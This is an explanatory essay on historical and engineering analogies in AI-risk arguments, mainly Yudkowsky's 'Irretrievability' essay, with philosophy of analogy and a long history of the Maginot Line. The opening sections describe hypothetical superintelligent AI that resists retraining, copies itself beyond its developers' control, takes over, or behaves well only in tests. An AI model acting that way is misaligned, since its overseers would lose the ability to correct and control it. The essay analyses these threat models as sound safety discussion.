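# Historical and engineering analogies in reasoning about AI risk: the Maginot Line, lost spacecraft and other precedents

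## What the comparisons are and what they are meant to show

Writers on AI risk use historical and engineering analogies to compare advanced artificial intelligence with an earlier undertaking, usually one that failed. They point to a lost spacecraft, or to the Maginot Line, a line of forts that the German army went around, and argue that the attempt to build very powerful AI has the same weakness.

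The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the founders of AI safety as a field, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building one with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Steven Adler explains in a review of the book that their case starts from misalignment, meaning that the system would pursue aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and training determines those aims only loosely. Adler repeats the book's example from evolution: natural selection favoured people who sought out fat and sugar, which partly explains a taste for ice cream, but nobody reasoning from nutrition alone would have predicted that people like it frozen.

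When a current AI system misbehaves, its developers can usually switch it off and retrain it. A superintelligence might resist, or copy itself onto computers its developers do not control. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to fight off changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Safety methods that developers can test only before the gap have to work after it.

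Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, draws the line in much the same place, at the point where an AI could take over the world if it chose to. Past that point, people can no longer rely on the AI being unable to take over, so they depend on what it decides to do. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when they have reached this point, and that a group of AI systems acting together might reach it even if no single system could.

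People look to precedents mainly because no superintelligence exists, so there are no past cases to study. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions fire, climate change, first contact with aliens and nuclear fission among the things writers have compared AI to. Other fields use analogy for the same reason. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes. Nobody can ask the potters what the marks meant, but potters in Peru today use such marks to tell whose pot is whose when several of them share a kiln. Researchers inferred that the ancient marks probably served the same purpose. Analogy may be the only way to reach a conclusion in such a case, though archaeologists dispute even that. A lack of other evidence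 explains why people use an analogy, but it doesn't make the analogy stronger.

### The argument of "Irretrievability"

The comparison that has drawn the longest recent dispute comes from Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Yudkowsky posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 4 May 2026. The 2025 book had already likened the control of superintelligence to launching space probes and running nuclear reactors, and Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how informative such comparisons are in their online *Resources for Chapter 10*. The essay rests on three cases:

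- In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, which ended contact for good.
- NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, probably because leaked fuel and oxidiser had built up in its feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded.
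- France spent heavily from 1929 on the border forts of the Maginot Line, and fell in 1940 after Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the French command had expected any advance to be slow.

Yudkowsky uses "curse" for a lasting feature of a project that exposes it to Murphy's law, the engineers' adage that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. The curse was inaccessibility for Viking 1, novelty for Mars Observer, and for France what he calls ruin, a loss that leaves nothing for another attempt.

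1. Some projects allow no second attempt. France could not go back to 1929 and extend its forts. Recoverable errors along the way do not change this: a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders ordinarily get one run at the company before the money or the staff's hope gives out.
2. Tests under safe conditions differ from real use. No vacuum chamber on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. With AI the difference is unavoidable, because any experiment that people are sure to survive is an experiment on a system that cannot kill them. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower can work out which sum is worth stealing.
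3. A means of correction can itself fail. Viking's engineers had foreseen that something might go wrong and had given the lander a way to receive new software by radio. Then an update cut off all further updates. Wings hold an aeroplane up, in Yudkowsky's comparison, without removing its weight, and the weight matters again as soon as the wings stop working.
4. Serious engineers have still lost such projects. The Mars Observer team could learn from earlier probes, test on the ground and apply physical laws that they knew, for their purposes, exactly. They also had years to think about what might go wrong with that one mission.
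5. People understand AI less well than those engineers understood their machines. AI developers have recipes that work, Yudkowsky writes, but so did medieval alchemists, who could not say in advance which new recipe would work or why.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth step, which Yudkowsky supports with an invented case. An aerospace engineer is asked to apply NASA's methods to a contagious virus that reverses ageing, and refuses. Engineers use those methods, with great effort, to make an idea work in practice when people already understand why it should work. Nobody has such an idea for the virus, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody has one for a safe superintelligence either. He concludes that no wise engineer would try to build one with anything like present methods.

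He concedes that earlier probes and ground tests helped, and that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them. He also denies that he expects developers to get everything right from pure theory. His argument depends on the possibility that the lessons people learn beforehand will fall short, and that people will find this out only when it is too late to use the knowledge. It does not require a superintelligence that wins overnight. Critics reply, among other things, that experience with weaker AI systems may carry over much further than he allows.

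### Critical tries and first tries

The phrase "you only get one try" conflates two properties of an attempt. A critical try is one whose failure is unacceptable and rules out another attempt. A first try differs in important ways from everything people have tried before.

Driving a car shows that a first try need not be a critical one, and vice versa. A learner in an empty car park is making a first try, but if the engine stalls, the learner can just start it again. Someone on their thousandth trip along a cliff road is making a critical try, because a mistake could be fatal. A learner's first drive along that road would be both a first try and a critical one.

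Being first is a matter of degree. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes two cases near opposite ends of the scale. One is a launch into orbit when no rocket has yet reached space. The other is a flight to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts there and back. That flight is still critical, since the crew may die if it fails, but only the crew is new. The war of 1940 falls somewhere between, because France had fought Germany before, but never with the weapons of that year.

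Whether an attempt is critical also depends on who bears the loss. Yudkowsky says that Mars Observer was a single chance for a scientist who had staked part of a career on it, but not for humanity. Adler similarly says that a space agency that loses a lander can try again, given some years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

It is useful to separate the two properties because they call for different remedies. Kokotajlo suggests that developers can make an attempt less of a first try by running large tests in conditions close to real use, provided that the AI cannot tell the tests from the real thing. They can make it less critical by adding monitoring and layers of redundancy, so that a failure does not become a catastrophe. Yudkowsky answers the second remedy with the third step of his argument, which is that the safeguards then have to work.

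Yudkowsky calls a problem "one-shot" if nobody can undo a bad enough failure or try again after it. He also proposes the name "irretrievability", because he finds that people misunderstand "one-shot". Some of the essay's readers use "one-shot" only for attempts that are both critical and largely new. Yudkowsky's test depends only on what remains possible after the failure, and it applies to the whole project. For example, showing that France could recover from losing a particular battle does not show that it could recover from losing the war.

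These definitions don't imply that failure is likely. Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a newly bought bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the bottle contains a deadly poison, yet people take it without a thought because the chance of poison is so small. The moon landing was a hard technical feat that succeeded on the first attempt, after much work in settings that were less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. Calling superintelligence a one-shot problem therefore describes how bad a failure would be, but leaves open how likely it is. The three historical cases may or may not help answer that second question.

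### Four jobs an analogy can do

An analogy can explain an idea, show that something is possible, suggest a cause to look for, or support an estimate of how likely an outcome is. Each of these uses requires more evidence than the one before it. People who disagree about a comparison often have different uses in mind.

A comparison used only to explain an idea does not have to describe a real event. The ten-dollar loan explains well why safe tests can mislead, and it would do so even if no lender had ever tried it. Yudkowsky also invents a French official of 1929 who insists that the country will get "lots of tries at killing German soldiers", and the explanation does not depend on such an official having existed. The comparison has worked if the listener can now state the idea correctly, though this leaves open whether the idea is true of AI. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons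 for AI from nuclear history, likewise finds uses for that comparison, such as supplying concepts, that do not depend on a close likeness between the two technologies.

A writer can show that something is possible with a single real case, provided the facts about it are accurate. Viking 1 is a counterexample to the claim that being able to send corrections later removes the danger of a permanent mistake, no matter how many other spacecraft have taken updates without trouble. The case has to be an instance of the general claim under dispute, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. Either side can argue this way, since the moon landing proves that people sometimes succeed at a hard thing the first time.

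The third use of a comparison is to suggest a cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed in 1934 that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and trials on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The similarity gave him a hypothesis to test, and the trials provided the evidence for it.

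Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, call an analogy "generative" when it produces a research strategy. They distinguish this from using an analogy to predict a further property of the less familiar thing, or to persuade people to see it in a certain way. Each use has its own standard, and a generative analogy succeeds if the research it prompts is fruitful. The physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating a four-letter code into a twenty-letter one, which prompted other scientists to test coding schemes. Lord Kelvin's comparison of atoms to vortices did not lead to fruitful research. Ratti and Zuchowski warn that scientists seldom write up analogies that failed, so the published record makes the method look better than it is.

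The loss of Viking 1 is a reason to ask whether an update to an AI system could disable the means of making the next one, and the loss of Mars Observer is a reason to look for faults that build up too slowly for a short test to catch. For a comparison to be useful in this way, the explanation of the original failure must be right, or at least probable, and the same mechanism must be able to arise in an AI system. Someone still has to examine the system to find out whether it has the fault.

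Analogies need the most support when they are used to estimate likelihood. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. No shared equations connect a Mars probe or a French fort with an AI system. The other way to estimate likelihood is to gather past cases, including successes, that resemble the new one in the respects that decided their outcomes, and calculate what share failed. A writer who picks three cases because they ended badly cannot calculate that share from them, however well each case illustrates its point.

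Yudkowsky's essay uses comparisons in all four ways, and he does not always say when he is switching from one to another. His first and third steps need only a real example or two. But he also says that a team relying on software updates to make its probe safe would have less than a 10% chance of landing it, and that aligning a superintelligence is "of course" not the sort of thing anyone has ever got right on the first try. Those are claims about likelihood, and his conclusion about what a wise engineer would refuse to build depends on them.

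## When a comparison is evidence for its conclusion

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the source case, to reach a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The arguer points out features that the two share, adds that the source case has a further feature, and infers that the target has it too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. Since Earth has living creatures, he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets do too.

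Arguing from Mars Observer that superintelligence will fail has the same form as arguing from the moon landing that it will succeed. Good and bad analogies share this form, so the strength of an analogy has to come from something else.

### Counting similarities

John Stuart Mill thought people could measure the strength of an analogy by counting shared properties. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he reasoned, there is a 0.9 chance that they agree in any other. He meant this only for things people already knew a great deal about, and he dismissed Reid's argument about the planets because people knew so little about them.

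The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why counting fails, one of which is that nobody can say what counts as a single property. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, beginning with "giving light" and "colour of the light". Another writer could combine those two items, or split a later one into three, and Mill's ratio would change even though the facts stayed the same.

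Many shared properties are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" does among lines: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to think lines of equal length do. The person listing the properties is usually an advocate looking for similarities or a critic looking for differences, so the list is not a random sample.

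### From shared features to shared causes

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explains analogy by comparing relations instead of counting shared features. She argues that people who hear an analogy carry over the relations between things and leave behind most of the things' own attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, whether or not both are cylindrical.

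People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over that the sun is more massive than a planet and ignore that it is hotter, because mass, distance and attraction together explain why the planet goes round the sun, and heat plays no part. To apply this to the Maginot Line, one would set aside the concrete and the guns and state the relations: the defence was strong where its builders expected an attack, and the attacker could choose another route.

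A close match of relations can still support a bad argument. Gentner treats the plausibility of an analogy's conclusion as separate from its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a closer match makes the argument weaker. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is freezing, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

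It therefore matters whether a shared feature helps cause the outcome, hinders it or has no effect. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, made this central to her 1966 account of analogy. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source case and one for the target. The rows show similarities and differences between the cases, and the columns show how the features within each case depend on one another, which for Hesse generally meant causally.

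Hesse accepted an analogy only if it met three conditions. Some of the similarities had to be observable without a theory. In the source case, the shared features had to be causally connected to the feature being inferred. And the target could not be known to lack a property essential to that causal connection. These conditions exclude the swans, but they also exclude some good arguments. Franklin predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning because they attracted electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal connection between this property and the twelve on his list, yet the prediction was reasonable enough to justify his call for an experiment.

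Paul Bartha kept Hesse's table and relaxed her conditions. In his "articulation model", the link in the source case may be causal, but it may also be a mathematical proof, an explanation or a strong correlation. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, gives a short version of the test, which one can apply in three steps:

1. State the link between the known features of the source case and the outcome, and list the features on which that link depends. Bartha calls these the critical factors.
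2. Find what would correspond to each critical factor in the target.
3. Check that the target is known to have at least one of them, and is not known to lack any.

If the target lacks a critical factor, that difference is a critical disanalogy and defeats the argument. Other differences don't matter, however many there are. Bartha claims only that an analogy that passes his test has a conclusion worth investigating.

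The test doesn't count a factor against an analogy if nobody has been able to check it, so analogies pass more easily when people know little about the target. Since nobody has built a superintelligence, many analogies with it may pass, including some that support opposite conclusions.

### An example: atoms and violin strings

Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain why. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney suggested that the lines came from vibrations within molecules, like the harmonics of a violin string. In Hesse's table the analogy looks like this:

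| | Violin string (source case) | Hydrogen (target) |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives off | Sound at certain frequencies only | Light at certain frequencies only |
| How people perceive frequency | As pitch | As colour |
| Cause of the separate frequencies | The string can vibrate only in certain patterns | Parts of the molecule may vibrate only in certain patterns (inferred) |

The analogy meets Hesse's conditions. People can hear pitch and see colour without any theory of waves. In the left-hand column, the way the string vibrates causes the separate frequencies. Physicists in 1871 knew too little about the inside of a molecule to rule out that kind of vibration there.

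It also passes Bartha's test. In the source case, the link is explanatory, since the string's vibrations account for its separate frequencies. Hydrogen also has separate frequencies, and nobody knew of a critical factor that it lacked. The conclusion was therefore worth investigating, and it led to a prediction. A string's harmonics are in whole-number ratios to one another, so physicists looked for such ratios among the frequencies of the spectral lines.

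The search failed. In 1913, Niels Bohr traced the lines to quantum jumps within the atom, which have no counterpart in a violin string. An analogy can therefore pass both tests and still have a false conclusion. This one was still useful to physicists because they could test its conclusion by measuring the spectrum.

### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

The philosopher John Norton thinks the search for a general scheme for analogical inference is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he lists analogies that looked strong and failed. Observers took dark areas on the moon for seas and lines on Mars for canals. Physicists supposed that light, being a wave, needed a medium, as sound needs air. Requiring a causal connection would not have excluded these analogies, since water is causally connected to seas, and a medium to the waves it carries.

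Philosophers respond to such failures by adding conditions to their schemes. Norton objects that the additions never end, and that users eventually always have to fall back on judgement. He also argues that because Bartha's model carries explanations, predictions and correlations from one case to another, a fully formal version would need formal rules for what makes each of those good.

Norton proposes that a particular fact true of both cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy", justifies an analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops catching the sun. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon just as they do on Earth. Given that fact, Galileo needed only geometry to work out that some mountains were as high as four miles. His inference depended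 little on the moon's resemblance to Earth, and Norton remarks that Galileo could equally have thought of a person's head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

An engineering example shows how people can test such a fact. Hot gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum through friction and loses heat to the walls. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers use it to calculate the heat loss. This method, called the "Reynolds analogy", treats both losses as results of one process. By measuring rather than weighing similarities against differences, engineers found that the analogy holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

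Bartha agrees that no universal logic of analogy exists, but says he never meant to supply one. Norton offers no rule for finding the fact of analogy either, so his own theory would fail by the standard he sets for others. Bartha mainly objects that people often learn the general fact last. For instance, they may know that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The proof for rectangles uses formulas for perimeter and area and a theorem about finding a maximum. Boxes have similar formulas and a similar theorem applies to them, so the guess is a good one even for someone who has not yet worked out the general result that covers both shapes.

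Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts much of this, including the practical use of a scheme like Bartha's, but says he is concerned only with what justifies an inference. In his view, a true fact of analogy justifies the inference even when the scientist cannot name it, and without such a fact the inference is a fallacy. He considers the violin string example a fallacy of this kind.

The two positions are compatible for most practical purposes. Bartha's test helps people decide what to investigate with the knowledge they have, while Norton's standard concerns whether any facts support the conclusion. Bartha's test is enough for someone who only wants developers to look for slow, hidden faults in AI systems. But to argue that superintelligence will probably fail as Mars Observer did, one needs a fact that is true of both and makes failure probable. Both are new, but that is not enough,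 because the first moon landing was also new and it succeeded.

### What one chosen failure shows about the failure rate

None of these accounts yields a probability. The usual way to get one is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses it takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A likelihood ratio close to 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

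The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that analogies fit the rule awkwardly because readers often already know the facts in them. Someone who knows that France fell in 1940 gains no new evidence from hearing it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies belong at an earlier stage, showing that a new hypothesis deserves a prior probability high enough to take seriously. But a reader who has never heard of Mars Observer does learn something from the story of its loss, and the rule can show how much.

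Suppose this reader doesn't know how often ambitious projects fail. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the rate is either 50% or 1% and the reader thinks these equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A writer who wants an example of failure searches 1,000 independent projects and reports one that failed.

If the rate is 1%, the chance that all 1,000 projects succeed is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so the writer has a probability of about 0.99996 of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 50%, the writer is practically certain to find one. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.99996, or about 1.00004, so the reader's probability for the higher rate should rise from 50% to about 50.001%.

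Three examples of failure are very weak evidence that projects fail often. If only 1% of projects fail, a writer who looks through 1,000 of them would still expect to find about ten failures, and would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least three. A much higher failure rate would make finding three almost certain, so the likelihood ratio between the two rates is only about 1.003.

The report is so uninformative because of selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they failed. The writer was going to return with a failure whichever rate was true, and the reader never hears about the successes. The effect depends on the size of the search:

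| Projects searched | Chance of finding a failure if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 50% | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the 50% rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% | 10.4 | 91% |
| 100 | 63.4% | almost 100% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | almost 100% | 1.00004 | 50.001% |

The figures depend on the projects succeeding or failing independently. If they all shared one design, so that either all failed or none did, searching through 1,000 would be no more likely to turn up a failure than checking one, and the ratio would be 50 again.

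Readers rarely know how many cases a writer passed over, and the writer may not know either, because much of the selection happens in memory. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a 2015 experiment in which people had to use an analogy to argue for a course of action. Their situations paralleled scenes in films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled the scene on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Superficial likeness therefore narrowed the choice of cases before anyone weighed their merits.

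Yudkowsky described the general problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), long before his essay on irretrievability. He imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but allows omissions. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A buyer who cannot examine the box has to allow for whatever the arguer noticed and left out.

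Selected evidence can still have some value. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that for many false claims, even a clever arguer cannot make a convincing case. If only one project in a million failed, a search through 1,000 projects would find a failure about one time in a thousand, so a writer who found one would have strong evidence that the failure rate is higher. A chosen failure can therefore count against the claim that such failures are extremely rare, as well as the claim that they never happen.

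### When a single case is informative

The first row of the table applies when the writer picks a project before knowing how it turned out. If the project fails, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the reader's confidence in the higher rate should rise from 50% to 98%. If it succeeds, that confidence should fall from 50% to about 34%. The case is informative because it could have counted against the writer's view.

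People can get the same benefit from history by choosing a rule for selecting cases before they look at outcomes, such as taking the first mission of every new type of spacecraft. They can also report all the successes along with the failures. Ten failures in 1,000 projects would overwhelmingly favor the 1% rate over a 50% rate, which would produce about 500 failures. Whether the 1% rate applies to AI would still depend on whether the projects resemble AI in the relevant respects.

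A case can also be informative if people know what caused the failure and find the same cause in the target. Suppose engineers discovered that another probe had the same fuel system as Mars Observer and faced an equally long flight. The loss of Mars Observer would then be a good reason to expect trouble, even if someone had picked it from 1,000 missions because it failed. The evidence is what engineers know about how fuel leaks through a valve, together with their inspection of the second probe, and neither depends on the number of missions searched.

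Even then, a known cause may not produce the same result every time. Other probes may have had the same leak and survived, and a writer looking only for failures would have missed them. An engineer can say that the second probe has a dangerous fault, but to estimate how likely it is to fail, they also need to know how many probes with that fault reached their destination.

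## The Maginot Line and the fall of France

A past failure is a useful guide only if people know what caused it. Historians have studied the fall of France for more than eighty years, with access to French and German archives, and still disagree about its causes. They do now reject the popular account, according to *The Maginot Line*, a Cardiff University page about the historian Kevin Passmore's research.

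In that story, the French remembered the trenches of the First World War, so they built a huge wall against the next German attack and sat behind it. The Germans then drove round the end. Cartwright's 2026 encyclopedia article *Maginot Line* calls the French reliance on fixed defences against a mobile enemy "utter folly". *U.S. Strategists Keep Getting France's Defeat Wrong*, a 2025 *Foreign Policy* article by the Syracuse University historian Alan Allport, gives American examples of the story. In one, the New York Times editorial board warns that the US armed forces are failing to adapt to new technology, as the French supposedly did.

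The story was also politically useful in France. Charles de Gaulle had argued for mobile warfare, and Vinen explains in *Bunker Mentality* that after 1945 de Gaulle's followers made the line a symbol of everything that had been wrong with the country. The politician Pierre Mendès France liked to recall the Parisian ladies who had raised money to plant roses along the line so that the bunkers would look more cheerful to the soldiers inside.

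### What the forts were for

In December 1925 the war minister Paul Painlevé set up a commission on frontier defence. Flint Whitlock writes that it identified the most likely invasion routes, including the one Germany had used in 1870. Laws passed in January 1930 and July 1934 funded the fortifications. In *What Was The Maginot Line?*, an extract from his 2025 history, Passmore counts nineteen large artillery forts and thirty-two smaller infantry forts between Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, and Lauterbourg on the Rhine. Machine-gun posts covered the Rhine, and more forts guarded the border with Italy. Hackenberg, the largest fort, had a crew of about a thousand and tunnels up to 96 metres deep, and it cost more than 170 million francs, excluding its guns.

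Karine Varley, who reviewed Passmore's book for *History Today*, puts the cost of the whole line at around six billion francs, or roughly seven billion euros today. Allport points out that France spent far more in the 1930s on modernising its battle fleet, which contributed nothing to the country's defence.

Stopping an invasion outright is only one reason to build forts. The military historian Bret Devereaux describes two others in *Collections* (2021), a series on his blog. Forts can delay an attack while the defending country assembles its army. The war of 1870 showed that an enemy with railways could overrun even a large country before it was ready. Forts can also close off some routes so that an attacker has to take others, which soldiers call "canalising" an attack. Devereaux says France built forts for this purpose before both world wars.

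The Maginot Line covered the French mobilisation in September 1939, as planned. It also channelled the German attack away from the fortified border, which Allport considers its main purpose. The First World War had devastated the industrial regions of north-eastern France, and French planners wanted the next German offensive to go through Belgium, where the French army could meet it on a narrow front outside France.

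### The plan to fight in Belgium

The French therefore had a reason for leaving most of the Belgian border open. The 1934 programme fortified only a few places in the north. After Belgium declared itself neutral in 1936, French ministers spoke in public of a continuous barrier along the frontier, but they did not fund one. Belgian neutrality also made the plan harder to carry out, because Belgium refused to let French and British troops in until 6:30 on the morning of the German attack. The troops then had to hurry to positions they had never occupied.

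General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, intended to send his best divisions as far as the river Dyle in Belgium and the town of Breda in the Netherlands. He left much weaker forces further south, where the Ardennes forest and the river Meuse seemed to protect the town of Sedan. The defences near Sedan only had to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrived.

For several months, Gamelin was right about where the Germans meant to attack. Hitler had wanted to strike through central Belgium in late 1939, but bad weather forced him to wait. Then, in January 1940, the Belgians obtained information about the German plan by chance. According to a 2001 article by the historian Tony Judt in The New York Review of Books, the leak made Gamelin surer than ever that the attack would come through Belgium. But the Germans knew about the leak, so they moved their main thrust to the Ardennes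 and kept a weaker force in central Belgium as a decoy.

Yudkowsky writes that French war games in the 1930s suggested that a German army could perhaps come through the Ardennes, and that the high command disregarded them. If so, French officers had thought of the danger, and the failure was that their superiors ignored the warning. Even so, the officers could have learned from the games only that such an attack might work, not that the Germans would choose that route, because the Germans did not choose it until 1940.

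### May and June 1940

On 10 May German forces crossed into Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, and Gamelin sent his best troops north to meet them. These troops did reasonably well at first. At Hannut, south-east of Brussels, French tanks got the better of a German armoured force on 13 May.

The same day, German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan, Monthermé and Dinant. Many of the French troops facing them were older reservists and recruits with hardly any training. Gamelin had no strategic reserve to send because it had already gone to Belgium. German tank divisions crossed the river and made for the Channel coast, behind the Allied armies. Passmore thinks the battle was arguably lost within another day. On 16 and 17 May, General Erwin Rommel's forces took 10,000 French prisoners and lost one officer and forty men.

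Belgium surrendered on 28 May, and ships evacuated 338,000 troops from Dunkirk. The Germans then broke through the remaining French lines on the Somme and the Aisne and entered Paris on 14 June. That day six German divisions also attacked the Maginot Line between Saint-Avold and Puttelange and forced the French to retreat, while other German troops approached the line from behind. Marshal Philippe Pétain formed a new government and asked for peace, and France surrendered on 22 June. Some of the forts held out longer. Plaques at Schoenenbourg honour a garrison that its own side "handed over" on 1 July "without having been defeated". Estimates of the French dead range from about 90,000 to 124,000. About 30,000 Germans died.

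### Whether the line failed

Allport replies that the line "accomplished exactly what it was designed to do". He says it steered the Germans towards Belgium and that they never took it by frontal assault. He sees no reason to blame the forts' designers for the French army's defeat in Belgium. The German attack of 14 June counts against part of this defence, but France had already lost by then.

Passmore's verdict is less favourable, and in Varley's summary he calls the line's contribution "mixed". It blocked the easiest routes to Paris, Alsace and Nice, and it became obsolete more slowly than other weapons did. Forts appealed to France partly because they let a country hold its border with fewer men, and France had a much smaller population than Germany. But Passmore finds that nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on the line at any given time, and that all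 the best divisions took a turn there. He writes that the weight of the line within the army hamstrung the operation in Belgium. This is a serious problem for Allport's view, because the forts could do everything their designers wanted and still contribute to the defeat by tying up soldiers whom Gamelin needed elsewhere.

Other historians think the ideas behind the line did the damage. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Robert Doughty and Michel Goya both trace French thinking in 1940 to Pétain, who had come out of the First World War convinced of the strength of the defence. That conviction encouraged the army to shelter behind the line and give up its means of attack. Passmore disagrees, arguing that an army that wanted only to shelter would not have rushed its best divisions into Belgium. He thinks the advance owed a good deal to officers who were tired of defensive thinking.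 In his account, the French lost after years of unresolved argument about how to fight, and no single "Maginot mentality" explains the result.

### Why the field army lost

The standard explanation comes from *Strange Defeat*, which the medieval historian Marc Bloch wrote within months of serving in the campaign as a reserve officer. Bloch blamed incompetent generals and a country too divided to prepare. French officers had learned to follow detailed orders, and when the situation changed they could not get new ones, because Gamelin had no radio link to his commanders at the front. German officers could act on their own initiative.

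Ernest May reversed Bloch's title in *Strange Victory* (2000) because he thought the German success was what needed explaining. Germany had weaker forces than France and its allies, even in tanks, and its leading generals considered the attack a gamble at long odds. May attributes the French defeat to a few avoidable errors, above all in intelligence. French officers explained away the signs that pointed to the Ardennes, and they had no staff assigned to analyse such reports and pass them on. Overconfidence made this worse, since French leaders knew they were stronger in several important respects, as BookPage's review notes. May thinks if the French had expected the Ardennes attack, they might well have won and held their victory parade in Berlin.

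Judt, reviewing May's book, accepts that chance played a large part, but he thinks May would have to change far too many things to turn the defeat into a victory. May offers the success at Hannut as evidence of what French tanks could do. Judt replies that the soldiers there were France's best and that they beat light German tanks in a secondary force. Even if they had met the main force and won, the French would still have had poor supplies, a slow chain of command and nothing in reserve.

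Judt also asks why France had such bad generals. Gamelin restored normal leave three days before the attack. General Charles Huntziger refused air cover to his troops at Sedan, where German dive-bombers broke their morale. Judt finds the same kind of incompetence in 1870, when French commanders misread railway timetables, sent supplies to the wrong places and lost whole armies at Sedan and Metz. In his view, an army that fails in the same way twice in seventy years has a problem that better luck would not fix. The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out the war of 1914–18, in which the French army held out for four years and ended on the winning side.

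Perhaps May and Judt disagree mostly about emphasis. A badly run army is vulnerable to certain kinds of attack, and whether the enemy tries one of them may be a matter of luck. May is most convincing about the change of plan in January 1940. If the Germans had kept to their first plan, their main force would have run into the best French divisions, and Varley agrees that this would have been much less immediately disastrous for France. Judt is more convincing about what happened after 13 May, because an army with reserves and working radios might have recovered from the surprise.

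### Yudkowsky's version and the corrections to it

Yudkowsky tells the story better than many who use it. He knows that the line was meant to stop Germany from winning before France could move up its troops. He also describes the French planners as fairly serious people who had calculated how long it would take to cross the Ardennes.

Other parts of his account are wrong or misleading. He says that the line ran along most of France's borders, including those with countries that Germany might invade first, and he presents the Ardennes as one of a few gaps. But most of the Belgian border had no major forts, because the French planned to fight on the other side of it. This mistake affects his lesson, because when he talks about going back to 1929 to extend the forts, he makes it sound as though the French simply needed more wall. He also claims that the forts would "trivially" have won the First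 World War for the defence if built in time. But the main German attack of 1914 came through Belgium, so forts on the German border would not have been in its way.

A commenter on the essay, who cited Devereaux and the history forum AskHistorians, objected that the French had built the line to avoid another war of attrition. According to the commenter, they wanted to force a single decisive battle, preferably in Belgium, and they got one but lost it. The commenter added that French leaders had misjudged what defeat would mean. They expected to give up some territory or money, as countries had after earlier wars, and did not expect a long German occupation of Paris. The commenter did not think any of this fatally undermined Yudkowsky's argument.

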